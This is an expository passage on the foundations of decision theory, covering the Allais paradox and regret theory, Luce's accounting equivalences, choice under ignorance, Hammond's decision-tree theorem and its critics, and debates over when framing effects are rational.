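Regret theory's explanation works only if the gambles have separate draws. Let Φ be 1 for $1 million against nothing, 0.05 for $5 million against $1 million, and 1.2 for $5 million against nothing. In the table of 100 tickets, K beats L by 0.01 × 1 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. M beats N by the same amount, because tickets 12 to 100 cancel, so the agent doesn't make the Allais choices. If M and N have separate draws, M's advantage becomes

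0.099 × 1 − 0.011 × 0.05 − 0.089 × 1.2 ≈ −0.008,

and the agent chooses N. Each gamble has the same distribution as before, and all that has changed is whether one draw settles both.

### Which premise people violate

Schmidt and Seidl (2014), in *Reconsidering the common ratio effect*, tested the premises on 162 students at Kiel University. They used a small version of Kahneman and Tversky's choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and paid the students according to the outcome. Each student saw one of four versions:

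| Version | Chose the €3 option |
| --- | --- |
| €3 for certain, or an 80% chance of €4 | 49% |
| Two stages: a 75% chance of nothing, otherwise the choice above | 50% |
| One stage, with the riskier option's chance of nothing split into 5% and 75% | 45% |
| One stage, with the chance of nothing merged into 80% | 27% |

Going from the first row to the second tests compound independence, and the students' choices barely changed. Their choices also changed little when Schmidt and Seidl multiplied out the probabilities but left the branches separate. The large drop came when they merged the branches. On this evidence, people who seem to violate independence are violating coalescing. However, each group had only about 40 students, and the difference between the split and merged versions is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.043) but not in a two-sided test (p = 0.087).

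Other experiments give conflicting evidence about which principle people violate, compound independence or reduction. Kahneman and Tversky also found that compound independence held, since 78% of their participants chose the option with the smaller prize in a two-stage version, about as many as chose it when it was certain. But in a similar experiment in 1998, Robin Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden found that 38% chose the risky option in the plain choice and 66% in the two-stage version. Schmidt and Seidl could not explain the difference. *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* and *Decisions with Compound Lotteries* both report violations of reduction. The latter compared the certain sums that 125 people considered as good as various simple and compound lotteries.

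There is more agreement that splitting affects the Allais choices. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* (Weber, 2007) found that splitting the outcomes eliminated the paradox. *Allais Paradoxes Can be Reversed by Presenting Choices in Canonical Split Form* separates coalescing from a weak form of cancellation and finds that, after allowing for random error, people still violate cancellation, but in the opposite direction to the Allais choices. So if someone always split gambles into matching branches before choosing, their choices would no longer depend on how a display grouped the events, but might still violate independence.

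### Luce's accounting equivalences

Luce treats the same issue without assuming known probabilities. He divides subjective expected utility, the kind that Savage derived, into four principles of rationality:

- *Transitivity*, which he combines with the assumption that the agent can compare any two gambles. Together they give an ordering.
- *Monotonicity*: replacing a prize with a preferred one, which may itself be a gamble, improves the gamble.
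- *Likelihood dominance*: in a gamble with two prizes, making the better prize more likely improves the gamble.
- *Accounting equivalences*: the agent is indifferent between gambles that give the same consequences under the same conditions, whatever the order of the events.

If there are enough different prizes and events, these principles imply that the agent has utility and probability functions and maximises expected utility. The converse also holds, so an expected-utility maximiser must accept every accounting equivalence, however complicated.

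Luce then asks what happens if the agent accepts only the simplest ones. Write aEb for the gamble that gives a if event E occurs and b otherwise, and ~ for indifference. Two of the simplest equivalences are

- *idempotence*: aEa ~ a
- *event commutativity*: (aEb)Fb ~ (aFb)Eb

In event commutativity, the agent gets a if both E and F occur and b otherwise, and doesn't care which event comes first. Luce and Louis Narens showed in 1985 that these two equivalences, an ordering, monotonicity and some technical assumptions lead to a rank-dependent rule. If the agent prefers a to b, then

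U(aEb) = S(E)U(a) + (1 − S(E))U(b).

If a is the worse prize, a different weight S′(E) replaces S(E), so an event's weight can depend on whether it brings the better or the worse prize. A third equivalence, that aEb is as good as b(not E)a, requires S(E) + S′(not E) = 1, so a single weighting function is enough.

Event commutativity doesn't require the weights to be probabilities. When a is the better prize, it gets the weight S(E)S(F) in one order and S(F)S(E) in the other, and these products are equal whatever the weights are.

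A slightly more complicated equivalence is much more restrictive. Suppose an agent tosses a penny and a dime, both fair. It gets $50 if the penny lands tails. If the penny lands heads, it gets $100 if the dime lands heads and nothing if the dime lands tails. There are two ways to arrange the tosses:

- Penny first: tails pays $50, and heads leads to a toss of the dime for $100 or nothing.
- Dime first: heads leads to a toss of the penny for $100 or $50, and tails leads to a toss of the penny for nothing or $50.

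Let utility equal money, and let s be the weight that the agent gives to the better side of a fair coin. If s is at most 1/2, the dime toss in the penny-first version is worth 100s, which is no more than $50. The whole gamble is then worth

50s + (1 − s)100s = 150s − 100s².

In the dime-first version, the penny toss is worth 50 + 50s after heads and 50s after tails, so the gamble is worth

s(50 + 50s) + (1 − s)50s = 100s.

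With s = 1/4, the agent values the same gamble at $31.25 in one arrangement and $25 in the other. The two values are equal only if s = 1/2, and a similar calculation rules out weights between 1/2 and 1. So an agent that already has an ordering and respects monotonicity can choose any weight for a fair coin, but accepting this equivalence fixes the weight at 1/2.

Luce considers the accounting equivalences the least plausible of the four principles as a description of how people behave, and the least studied. He notes that many students of decision theory have trouble recognizing any but the simplest, and that experimenters had demonstrated the Allais paradox only with one-stage gambles. The paradox therefore refutes the combination of monotonicity and reduction, and the little evidence from gambles whose stages were kept separate supported monotonicity. Luce still lists the equivalences among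 the principles of rationality, because his doubts are about what people do.

An agent can also ignore differences that it shouldn't. Luce considers the assumption that people evaluate a gamble with both gains and losses as if they received the gains and the losses in two independent gambles. For example, winning $10 on heads and losing $10 on tails would be as good as tossing two coins, one to win $10 or nothing and the other to lose $10 or nothing. These are not equivalent, because the person would break even half the time with two coins but never with one. In a 1968 study by Slovic and Lichtenstein, most participants failed to distinguish gambles of these two kinds. Adding this assumption to Luce's other axioms produces a generalisation of prospect theory, so ignoring more differences doesn't always bring an agent closer to expected utility.

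### How much invariance contributes

For gambles with known probabilities, the strongest equivalence makes the agent evaluate only final distributions over outcomes. Deriving expected utility from this also requires monotonicity and transitivity, neither of which follows from the other premises.

Monotonicity is needed to derive independence. An agent that applies rank-dependent utility to final probabilities treats all equivalent gambles alike and has transitive preferences, but it violates independence.

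For transitivity, return to the flats. Let A and B be lotteries over Ash, Beech and Cedar, and let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the amounts by which A's probabilities of the three flats exceed B's. Suppose the agent prefers A to B when

(d₁ − d₂)(d₂ − d₃)(d₃ − d₁) > 0,

prefers B to A when the product is negative, and is otherwise indifferent. This agent uses only final probabilities. It also satisfies independence, because mixing both lotteries with a third, with probability p on the originals, multiplies every difference by p and the product by p³, which leaves the sign unchanged. But for Ash against Beech the differences are 1, −1 and 0, and the product is 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 2. Beech against Cedar and Cedar against Ash also give 2, so the agent has the original cycle.

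| Rule | All equivalent gambles alike | Monotonicity | Transitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | yes | yes | yes |
| Rank-dependent utility on final probabilities | yes | no | yes |
| Rank-dependent utility, stage by stage | no | yes | yes |
| Product rule for the flats | yes | yes | no |

Invariance to the structure of gambles, as well as to their wording, therefore makes the difference between a rank-dependent rule and expected utility for an agent that already has an ordering and respects monotonicity. But an agent can reject reduction and still give the same answer to every rewording of a two-stage gamble, so training or testing it on paraphrases wouldn't ensure that it accepts reduction.

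## Theorems that derive a general rule partly from invariance

Some theorems seem to derive more from invariance than reduction provides, including the ordering itself. But their conditions require invariance to much more than changes in wording, and the theorems also need other premises.

### Gold and List on the order of considerations

People usually think of some relevant points before they answer a question, and the wording can affect which points come to mind first. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, build a model of framing effects on this idea. Their agent has to decide on a *target proposition*, such as "I should rent Ash", and considers some *background propositions* on the way. Its *initial disposition* on a proposition is whether it would accept that proposition if it considered nothing else. The agent takes the propositions one at a time:

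1. If the propositions it has already accepted entail the new one, it accepts the new one. If they entail the negation, it accepts the negation.
2. If they entail neither, it follows its initial disposition.

Suppose a person is initially disposed to accept three propositions:

- Ash is near the station.
- If Ash is near the station, I should rent it.
- I should not rent Ash.

If they consider these in the order listed, they accept the first two, which entail that they should rent Ash, so they give up the third. If they start with "I should not rent Ash" and then recall that Ash is near the station, they have to reject the conditional and don't rent the flat.

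Gold and List call such dispositions *implicitly inconsistent* with respect to the target, meaning that one consistent set of propositions the agent is disposed to accept entails the target and another entails its negation. The agent need not be disposed to accept both a proposition and its negation. List had earlier proved the theorem that two orders can lead to opposite decisions on the target if and only if the initial dispositions are implicitly inconsistent with respect to it.

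The proof is short. If a consistent set of the agent's dispositions entails a proposition, the agent can reach it by considering that set first. Conversely, whenever the agent accepts a proposition, some consistent set of its dispositions entails it. So the agent can reach both the target and its negation exactly when one consistent set entails the target and another entails its negation.

In the disease problem, a person might accept both that it isn't worth risking that nobody is saved and that it is unacceptable to let some people die for certain. Gold and List suggest that the word "saved" brings the first principle to mind and "die" the second. Combined with the facts, the two principles lead to opposite choices. Gold and List explain preference reversals in the same way. A person may accept both that the bet with the better chance of winning is preferable and that the bet with the larger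 prize is, and may think of the first principle when choosing between the bets and the second when pricing them.

The invariance premise here is that the order of consideration does not affect the decision. Framing invariance is weaker, because every wording of a problem might lead the agent through the same order. The person above would then give a stable answer about Ash despite inconsistent dispositions.

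The theorem is also limited to ruling out opposite decisions. Someone who is disposed to accept the first two propositions about Ash, but has no disposition either way on renting it, will accept "I should rent Ash" after considering those two propositions but stay undecided if the question of renting comes first. We can exclude this variation too by requiring *complete* dispositions, meaning that for each proposition, the agent is disposed to accept either it or its negation.

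### Why consistent dispositions can still form a cycle

Logical consistency is a much weaker requirement than expected utility. The policy that prefers Ash to Beech, Beech to Cedar, and Cedar to Ash is logically consistent. Its three preferences don't contradict each other as propositions, because Gold and List assume only that nobody prefers x to y and also y to x. The policy will therefore accept all three, whatever order it considers them in.

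The cycle becomes inconsistent if the policy also tends to accept transitivity. If it considers Cedar and Ash first, it prefers Cedar. If it first accepts transitivity and the other two preferences, it must conclude that Ash is better than Cedar. To make its answer independent of the order, the policy must give up at least one of the four propositions (the three preferences and transitivity), but the one it gives up could be transitivity.

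An agent that accepts transitivity can still make the Allais choices, because "K is preferable to L" and "N is preferable to M" conflict only if the agent also accepts independence. Order-independence makes an agent apply its principles consistently, but it doesn't supply those principles.

Consistency is also hard to check. Gold and List point out that an agent could look through its dispositions for direct contradictions and still miss an implicit one, because finding it may require working out what many combinations of propositions entail.

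### Choice under ignorance

A second group of theorems concerns agents who know the outcome of each option in each state but know nothing about how likely the states are. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) compared rules for such choices by the axioms they satisfy. In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1977, first published in 1972), Arrow and Hurwicz looked for conditions that give no state special status and don't presuppose a fixed list of states.

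Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, states Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem precisely. It has two invariance premises:

- *Relabelling*: renaming the states or the options doesn't affect the choice.
- *Duplication*: splitting a state into several, in each of which every option pays what it paid before, doesn't affect the choice.

It has two other premises:

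- *Weak dominance*: if the agent would choose an option, it would also be willing to choose any available option that is at least as good in every state.
- *A menu condition*: an option that the agent chooses from a menu remains a choice when the menu shrinks, and if two options are both choices from a small menu, the agent chooses both or neither from a larger one.

The menu condition implies that for any list of states, the agent's choices come from a complete and transitive ordering. The ordering therefore comes from this condition, not from invariance, and the theorem shows how invariance affects an agent that already has one.

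An agent satisfies these premises if and only if it ranks options by their best and worst payoffs alone, and never ranks an option lower because one of these has increased. To see why, write each option as its list of payoffs:

1. With two states, (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good by relabelling.
2. If we split the second state, duplication implies that (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 10) are equally good.
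3. By relabelling, (0, 10, 10) is as good as (10, 10, 0). So (10, 0, 0) is as good as (10, 10, 0).
4. For any x between 0 and 10, weak dominance places (10, x, 0) between (10, 0, 0) and (10, 10, 0), so all three are equally good.

The middle payoff therefore makes no difference. By splitting the states further, we can show that a prize in one state out of a thousand is as good as the same prize in 999 of them.

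These premises exclude the *equal-probability rule*, which treats all states as equally likely and maximises expected utility. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, compares the options (8, 2) and (1, 7). Their averages are 5 and 4, so the rule selects the first. If we split the second state in two, the options become (8, 2, 2) and (1, 7, 7), with averages of 4 and 5, and the rule selects the second. The result depends on how we divide the states, as in d'Alembert's mistake about the two coin tosses.

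### Which rules survive

Maximin survives, as does *maximax*, which chooses the option with the best possible payoff. So does the Hurwicz rule, which scores each option as

α × best payoff + (1 − α) × worst payoff,

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures optimism. With α = 0.3, (8, 2) scores 3.8 and (1, 7) scores 2.8, however often we duplicate the states. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) points out that the weights could also vary with the best and worst payoffs, so the family is larger than the Hurwicz rules.

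Maskin presents three theorems by Milnor that show which further premises leave only one kind of rule. All three use relabelling, the menu condition, and a dominance condition, under which an agent never chooses an option when another is better in every state.

- *The Hurwicz rule* follows if we add duplication, continuity, and the requirement that rescaling all utilities in the same way doesn't affect the choice.
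- *Maximin* follows if we replace the rescaling requirement with one about hedging: if two options are both choices, so is an available option whose payoffs lie halfway between theirs.
- *The equal-probability rule* follows if we drop duplication and continuity, and instead require that paying the same bonus on every option in one state doesn't affect the choice.

The hedging condition implies that only the worst payoff matters. The options (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0) are equally good, so (0, 5, 5), halfway between them, must be at least as good as either. A best payoff of 5 is therefore as good as one of 10 when the worst payoff is 0. Repeating the argument reduces the best payoff to 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. By continuity, (0, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 10).

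Arrow and Hurwicz's result also needs the menu condition. Minimax regret satisfies the relabelling and duplication conditions, but it ranks (10, 10, 0) above (10, 0, 0) because choosing (10, 0, 0) risks a regret of 10 in the second state.

### Duplication against dominance

Preferring (10, 10, 0) to (10, 0, 0) seems right, since the first is better in one state and worse in none. Dominance, in the sense used for expected utility, requires this preference, but Arrow and Hurwicz's premises imply indifference. Gustafsson uses much the same derivation to prove that no rule can satisfy all five of these conditions: duplication, transitivity, dominance, indifference between options that differ only by swapping two states, and that adding an option doesn't change the ranking of the others.

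Gustafsson presents this as a partial defence of the equal-probability rule. Critics reject the rule because it depends on how we divide the states, and he replies that every plausible rule does. For example, *leximin* compares worst payoffs, breaks ties by the second-worst, and so on. It respects dominance, but it is indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10), and when the second state is split in two, it prefers (0, 10, 10) to (10, 0, 0).

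Ken Binmore, whom Gustafsson is answering, considers duplication indispensable. He asks why, if we know nothing about the states, we should treat two copies of a state as two equally likely states. This is a good objection to the equal-probability rule, but avoiding the rule this way means giving up dominance, which is a serious loss. Gustafsson doesn't claim to solve the problem either. He suggests dividing states wherever some possible option would have different outcomes, but admits this would probably produce an enormous number of states.

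### Hammond's theorem about decision trees

Peter Hammond's 1988 theorem comes closest to deriving expected utility from invariance. It concerns *decision trees*, diagrams in which the agent makes choices at some points and chance or an unknown state of the world determines the path at others. Each path ends in a consequence. A policy specifies which moves are acceptable at every decision point, and must always accept at least one. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gives a plain summary, written by an AI model and endorsed by Hammond. The main premises are

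- *consequentialism*, which is an invariance condition: if two trees make the same consequences available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both
- *consistency across subtrees*: at every decision point, the agent does what it would do if the rest of the tree were the whole problem
- *unrestricted domain*: the policy covers every finite tree that one can build from the given consequences, with positive probabilities at each chance point

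Consequentialism goes far beyond framing invariance. It treats a single decision as equivalent to a series of decisions that could lead to the same results. It also includes reduction, because a plan's consequences are the final probabilities of the outcomes.

A policy meets all three premises if and only if its behaviour fits preferences that are complete and transitive, and that satisfy independence and a version of the sure-thing principle. Adding continuity gives expected utility. Hammond (2022) points out in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* that without continuity, some lexical rules also meet the premises.

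The flats show how the premises rule out cycles. The cyclic policy must accept at least one flat from the full set. If it accepts Ash, consequentialism requires it to be able to end up with Ash in any tree that offers all three flats. One such tree offers Beech first, then a choice between Ash and Cedar if the agent turns Beech down. Consistency requires the policy to take Cedar in that later choice, so it can never end up with Ash. The same argument excludes Beech if the later choice is between Ash and Beech. It excludes Cedar if the later choice is between Beech and Cedar.

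Independence follows from a tree that starts with a chance event:

1. With probability p, the agent gets to choose between A and B. Otherwise it gets C.
2. If the agent prefers A to B, consistency requires it to choose A when it gets the chance. The result of the whole tree is pA + (1 − p)C.
3. The tree makes two results available, pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C. By consequentialism, an agent that chooses directly between these two gambles must also take the first.

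The rank-dependent agent that makes the Allais choices can't meet both conditions. Suppose it gets $1 million if the ticket is numbered 12 to 100, and otherwise chooses between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The only options in this tree are K and L, and the agent prefers K. But at the later choice it prefers the gamble, as before, so it ends up with L.

Hammond now defends his approach by appeal to regret, starting from an example of Savage's. A man is buying a car for $2,134.56. Adding a radio would raise the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling. But if he already had the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. He can end up with the car with or without a radio whether he makes one decision or two, and Savage thinks it would be an error to pay for the radio in one case but refuse in the other.

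### Machina, McClennen and Levi

Mark Machina objected in 1989 to ignoring everything that happened earlier in a decision tree. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin asks for another toss, because his mother prefers tossing a coin to simply giving Abigail the treat. If she regarded the rest of the tree as a new problem, she would have to agree, and would have to keep tossing whoever won. Machina thinks she can reasonably refuse because Benjamin has had his chance. Similarly, an agent that violates independence may care about the risks it has already run.

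Hammond counts anything relevant as part of the consequences. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is then a different consequence from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her". This preserves the premises but makes the theorem less informative. If "getting nothing after giving up a certain million" can be a separate consequence, an agent can make the Allais choices without violating independence. The richer consequences also make the unrestricted domain less plausible, because the policy would have to cover trees in which Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss that never takes place.

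Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), defends *resolute choice*. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even if, without the plan, it would choose differently at a later decision. In the Allais tree it plans to take the certain $1 million and does so, which gives it K. It therefore reaches the same result in both trees, as consequentialism requires, but it violates independence and consistency across subtrees.

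One objection is that this means acting against one's current preferences. McClennen answers that agents who can carry out their plans do better, judged by the preferences they started with. This seems a fair reply for agents who can commit themselves, but it is less help to an agent that predicts it will give in.

Isaac Levi's *Consequentialism and Sequential Choice* (1991) rejects the equivalence between single decisions and series of decisions. At the start of a tree, an agent can only predict its later choices, not make them. If it predicts that it will take the gamble in the Allais tree, then K is not an option, although it would be in a direct choice between K and L. On this view the two trees are different problems, so it is not irrational to reach different results in them.

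Hammond would count the agent's failure to get K as a predictably regrettable consequence, because only the agent's own later choice prevents the agent from getting it. Levi's objection to calling the two trees the same problem still stands. The three critics reject either an invariance condition about the structure of decisions or the premise about subtrees, so none of them has to defend sensitivity to wording.

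### Does the theorem establish completeness?

Completeness comes partly from the set-up, since a policy always has to accept at least one option. If it accepts both of two options, they count as equally good in the theorem. In a comment on Grilo's summary, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that this concerns only how we can represent an agent's behaviour and doesn't show that the agent should have complete preferences when it compares its options.

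The objection is right about what the agent thinks, but the theorem still rules out some behaviour that incomplete preferences would normally produce. The planning board member prefers a budget of $191,000 to $190,000 but has no preference between either of them and $205,000. Offered all three at once, she would accept $191,000 or $205,000. Suppose instead that she can either take $191,000 or go on to choose between $190,000 and $205,000. Going on must be acceptable, because it is the only way to get $205,000. But she would then accept either budget, so she might end up with $190,000, which she would reject if offered all three at once.

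She therefore violates either consequentialism or consistency. She defends against the money pump by refusing anything worse than a budget she has already given up, which violates consistency.

### Dietrich and List on fixed reasons in changing contexts

Franz Dietrich and Christian List published a different account of context-dependent preferences in 2013. Their agent may change its preferences when the context changes, but only because different properties of the options matter to it. For example, a flat hunter may care about quiet and sunlight in one context and price in another. In each context, the agent has a complete and transitive ordering. Two conditions connect the contexts:

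- If two options have the same properties among those that matter in a context, the agent is indifferent between them.
- If more properties come to matter, but neither of two options has any of them, the agent's preference between those options stays the same.

Both are invariance conditions, since they specify which differences the agent should ignore. The theorem also assumes that for any two contexts, there is another whose relevant properties are exactly those relevant in both. Under that assumption, the two conditions hold if and only if one fixed *weighing relation* between sets of properties explains the agent's preferences in every context. The agent prefers one option to another exactly when the relation ranks the first option's relevant properties above the second's.

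To see why, suppose that in each of two contexts the agent compares a flat whose only relevant property is quiet with one whose only relevant property is sunlight. Switching from either context to one where only the properties relevant in both matter removes no relevant property that either flat has, so by the second condition the agent's preference stays the same. By the first condition, this holds even if the two contexts involve different flats. Quiet must therefore rank the same against sunlight in both contexts.

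A fixed weighing relation need not be transitive. Suppose that Ash is quiet but dark and expensive, Beech is sunny but noisy and expensive, and Cedar is cheap but noisy and dark. The agent could have these orderings:

| What matters | Ordering, best first |
| --- | --- |
| Quiet and sunlight | Ash, Beech, Cedar |
| Sunlight and low price | Beech, Cedar, Ash |
| Quiet and low price | Cedar, Ash, Beech |

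Suppose the agent prefers any flat with the relevant property when only one property matters, and is indifferent when none does. It then satisfies both conditions, even though it ranks quiet above sunlight, sunlight above low price, and low price above quiet. If comparing two flats always draws attention to the advantage of each, the agent's preferences form the original cycle, however we word the questions. A context in which all three properties matter would rule out this cycle, because the second condition would require a single ordering to contain all three preferences.

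The theorem doesn't imply framing invariance either. One advertisement might make only quiet matter to the agent, and another only sunlight. The agent would then choose Ash after reading the first and Beech after the second, even though its weighing relation stayed the same. We need a further condition to make the choices agree, as we do for Ahn and Ergin's agents, who maximise expected utility under each description.

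### The premises side by side

Milnor's maximin and equal-probability theorems have separate rows because they use different invariance conditions.

| Result | Invariance premises | Other premises | Conclusion | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold and List | The order of consideration never leads to opposite decisions | Accepted propositions override initial dispositions | No implicit inconsistency about the target | Which principles to accept, including transitivity and independence |
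| Arrow and Hurwicz | Relabelling, duplication | Weak dominance, menu condition | Only the best and worst payoffs matter | How to weigh the best against the worst |
| Milnor, maximin | Relabelling, duplication | Preference for options better in every state, menu condition, continuity, hedging | Maximin | The utilities |
| Milnor, equal probabilities | Relabelling, indifference to a bonus shared by all options in one state | Preference for options better in every state, menu condition | The equal-probability rule | The utilities and how to divide the states |
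| Hammond | The same available consequences lead to the same results | Consistency across subtrees, unrestricted domain | Ordering, independence and a sure-thing principle | The utilities, the beliefs and, without continuity, lexical rules |
| Dietrich and List | Indifference between options with the same relevant properties, no effect from properties that neither option has | An ordering in each context, a context for the shared concerns of any two contexts | One fixed weighing relation | Whether the relation is transitive, which properties matter, and attitudes to risk |

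## Deciding which differences are irrelevant

Hammond answered Machina's example of the mother and the treat by describing the consequences in more detail. That seems fair in this case, but the same method can make almost any choices look consistent. This is a problem for framing invariance as well as transitivity, because both depend on first judging which differences matter.

### How finely to distinguish options

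The philosopher John Broome raised the problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with a traveller called Maurice. Given a choice between home and Rome, Maurice stays at home. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. If he has three options, these preferences form a cycle. But Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he turned down mountaineering to stay at home. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, represents this by splitting "home" into two options. Maurice then has a transitive ranking, with the best first:

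1. staying at home when the alternative is Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering

We could apply the same method to the cyclic policy for choosing flats without having any such reason. We can call its options "Ash when the alternative is Beech", "Ash when the alternative is Cedar", and so on. This gives six options, each appearing in only one of the three choices, so the choices can't form a cycle. The method works for any set of pairwise choices, so if we can always split options, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices. Broome calls this the emptiness problem.

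Transitivity still requires Maurice to prefer the first way of staying at home to the fourth. But nobody can offer him that choice, because Rome and mountaineering can't each be the only alternative to staying at home. Transitivity therefore constrains only preferences he can never act on.

Making too few distinctions causes the opposite problem. In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when offered both apples. If the options are just pieces of fruit, these preferences form a cycle, so requiring transitivity would rule out the guest's polite choice.

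Framing invariance has the same two extremes. If every text is a separate problem, every policy is invariant. If all texts state the same problem, only a policy that always gives the same answer is invariant. Any useful version lies in between, and we can't use invariance itself to decide where.

Broome suggests two ways to limit the splitting of outcomes. The first counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If looking like a coward is no reason to avoid staying at home, Maurice has three options, and his preferences among them form a cycle. The second allows any distinction but requires indifference between outcomes unless they differ in a way that makes a preference rational. On the same assumption about cowardice, Maurice would have to be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, which conflicts with his other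 preferences.

Both remedies require someone to judge which preferences are reasonable before transitivity can rule anything out. Broome uses this against the *moderate Humean*, who holds that preferences must be consistent but that no preference is irrational by itself. He concludes that moderate Humeans must either accept any pattern of choices or give up their position.

James Dreier tries to defend the moderate Humean by asking what Maurice cares about. Suppose Maurice could imagine choosing between mountaineering and staying at home as he would if Rome were the alternative. If he would stay at home, Dreier counts his original choices as rational. If he simply hadn't noticed that they form a cycle, they are irrational. Mamou objects that this test doesn't work for everyone. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but because Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home.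 Her reason distinguishes two ways of going to Rome, so a question about two ways of staying at home misses it. Extending the test to every option and every alternative would require her to have preferences about a large number of impossible choices.

Philip Pettit argues that people want options for their properties. For example, John wants to go to the cinema, but going would disappoint his mother, which he doesn't want. Pettit concludes that decision theory needs an account of which outcomes count as the same, and that this account should come from our everyday understanding of people's motives. Mamou finds the appeal to everyday psychology unsupported, but agrees that decision theory is incomplete, because it assumes that the description of a decision already includes everything the agent cares about. That seems right, and it means we can't say that someone has intransitive preferences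 or is showing a framing effect without assuming something about what matters to them.

### When two descriptions state the same problem

The assumption that the differences are irrelevant is more controversial in some framing experiments than in others. Jullien's *All Frames Created Equal Are Not Identical* uses the psychologist Deborah Frisch's distinction between *strict framing*, where two texts describe exactly the same situation, and *loose framing*, where the situations differ but are equivalent according to economic theory.

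Jullien classes the disease problem as strict because ordinary language is enough to show that the programmes have the same consequences. One of Kahneman and Tversky's problems about money is loose. In one version, a person receives 1,000 and chooses between 500 more for certain and an even chance of 1,000 more. In the other, the person receives 2,000 and chooses between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both versions offer a final gain of 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Economic theory treats them as the same because it counts only final wealth. Someone who minds losing money they have already received could reasonably say the two versions differ.

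Psychologists have disputed whether even the disease problem's two framings are equivalent. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes several of their objections. Anton Kühberger pointed out in 1995 that "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. The framing effect disappeared when he added that they would not be saved. David Mandel argued that people naturally read the sentence as "at least 200 people will be saved". McKenzie and colleagues are unconvinced by this explanation because similar effects occur with gambles over money, where "at least" is not a plausible reading.

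Partly because of this controversy, Kahneman and Tversky eventually let the decision maker judge, "after due consideration of both problems", whether the differences between them justify different choices. This avoids imposing the experimenter's view of which problems are equivalent. But then a person who sincerely thinks every difference matters could never violate invariance.

### Information in the wording

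McKenzie and colleagues think invariance is a sound norm only if the frames carry no relevant information and the person's preferences are complete. They argue that typical framing effects are neither *errors* (violations of a rational norm in an experiment) nor *mistakes* (bad choices in ordinary life).

Two sentences can be logically equivalent and still tell the listener different things, because speakers choose their words to fit the situation. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was full before, and listeners know this. In an experiment by Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, participants had a full cup and an empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour half the water into the empty cup and then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on the edge of the table. Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had been full than those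 asked for a half-full cup.

A made-up example shows how this can justify a framing effect. Suppose a new treatment is equally likely to be better or worse than the standard one. A doctor who knows which it is quotes the survival rate 80% of the time if it is better and 40% of the time if it is worse, and otherwise quotes the mortality rate. If a patient hears the survival rate, the probability that the treatment is better is

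(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3.

If the patient hears the mortality rate, the probability that the new treatment is better than the standard one is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1/4. A patient who doesn't know the standard treatment's survival rate should therefore be more willing to accept the new treatment after hearing its survival rate than after hearing its mortality rate. This patient could have a single utility function and probability function and still respond differently to two logically equivalent texts. A policy that ignored the wording would lose the information it carries about how the treatments compare.

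Evidence also suggests that such inferences cause framing effects. In a 2017 study by Lim Leong and colleagues, people thought a basketball player more valuable if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%". A second group estimated how a typical player performs, and those who read "made" tended to give lower estimates. A third group read that the player made 40% and missed 60%, along with an estimate from someone in the second group. They valued the player more if the estimate came from someone who had read "made". The inference alone was therefore enough to produce the effect. In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect for the player, but the usual effect for a medical treatment.

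We can restore invariance in these cases by including the speaker's choice of words in the problem. The same method made Maurice's preferences transitive, but if we used it freely, we could excuse any framing effect. McKenzie and colleagues limit it by requiring evidence that certain conditions lead speakers to choose a frame and that those conditions justify the listener's response. They concede that nobody has shown this for problems like the disease problem. Both programmes in that problem are described in the same frame, so the wording would have to convey something that favoured one programme over the other.

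### Imprecise and conflicting values

The second argument for reasonable framing effects is that people's preferences are often incomplete. If preferences are complete and transitive, one option on a menu will usually be the best, because exact ties are rare and any small improvement breaks them. If frames carry no information, anyone who chooses differently in two frames has then made at least one inferior choice. (The disease problem could be an exception. Each programme saves 200 people on average, so a person who cares only about that average can choose either.)

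Someone's values may instead be too imprecise to rank two options, as when the planning board member has no preference between budgets of $191,000 and $206,000. If she chooses one budget under one framing and the other budget under a different framing, neither choice is wrong.

If she makes two such choices in different frames, swapping budgets each time, she could still end up with a budget she considers worse than her first, as in the money pump for incomplete preferences. McKenzie and colleagues accept that harmless choices can combine badly, as in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment where people chose a sure gain and a risky loss. They reply that such combinations may be rare outside the laboratory, and that people often avoid them by letting an arbitrary first choice guide later ones. But someone who does this will choose the same way in later frames as in the first, so this reply defends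 framing effects between people better than those within one person.

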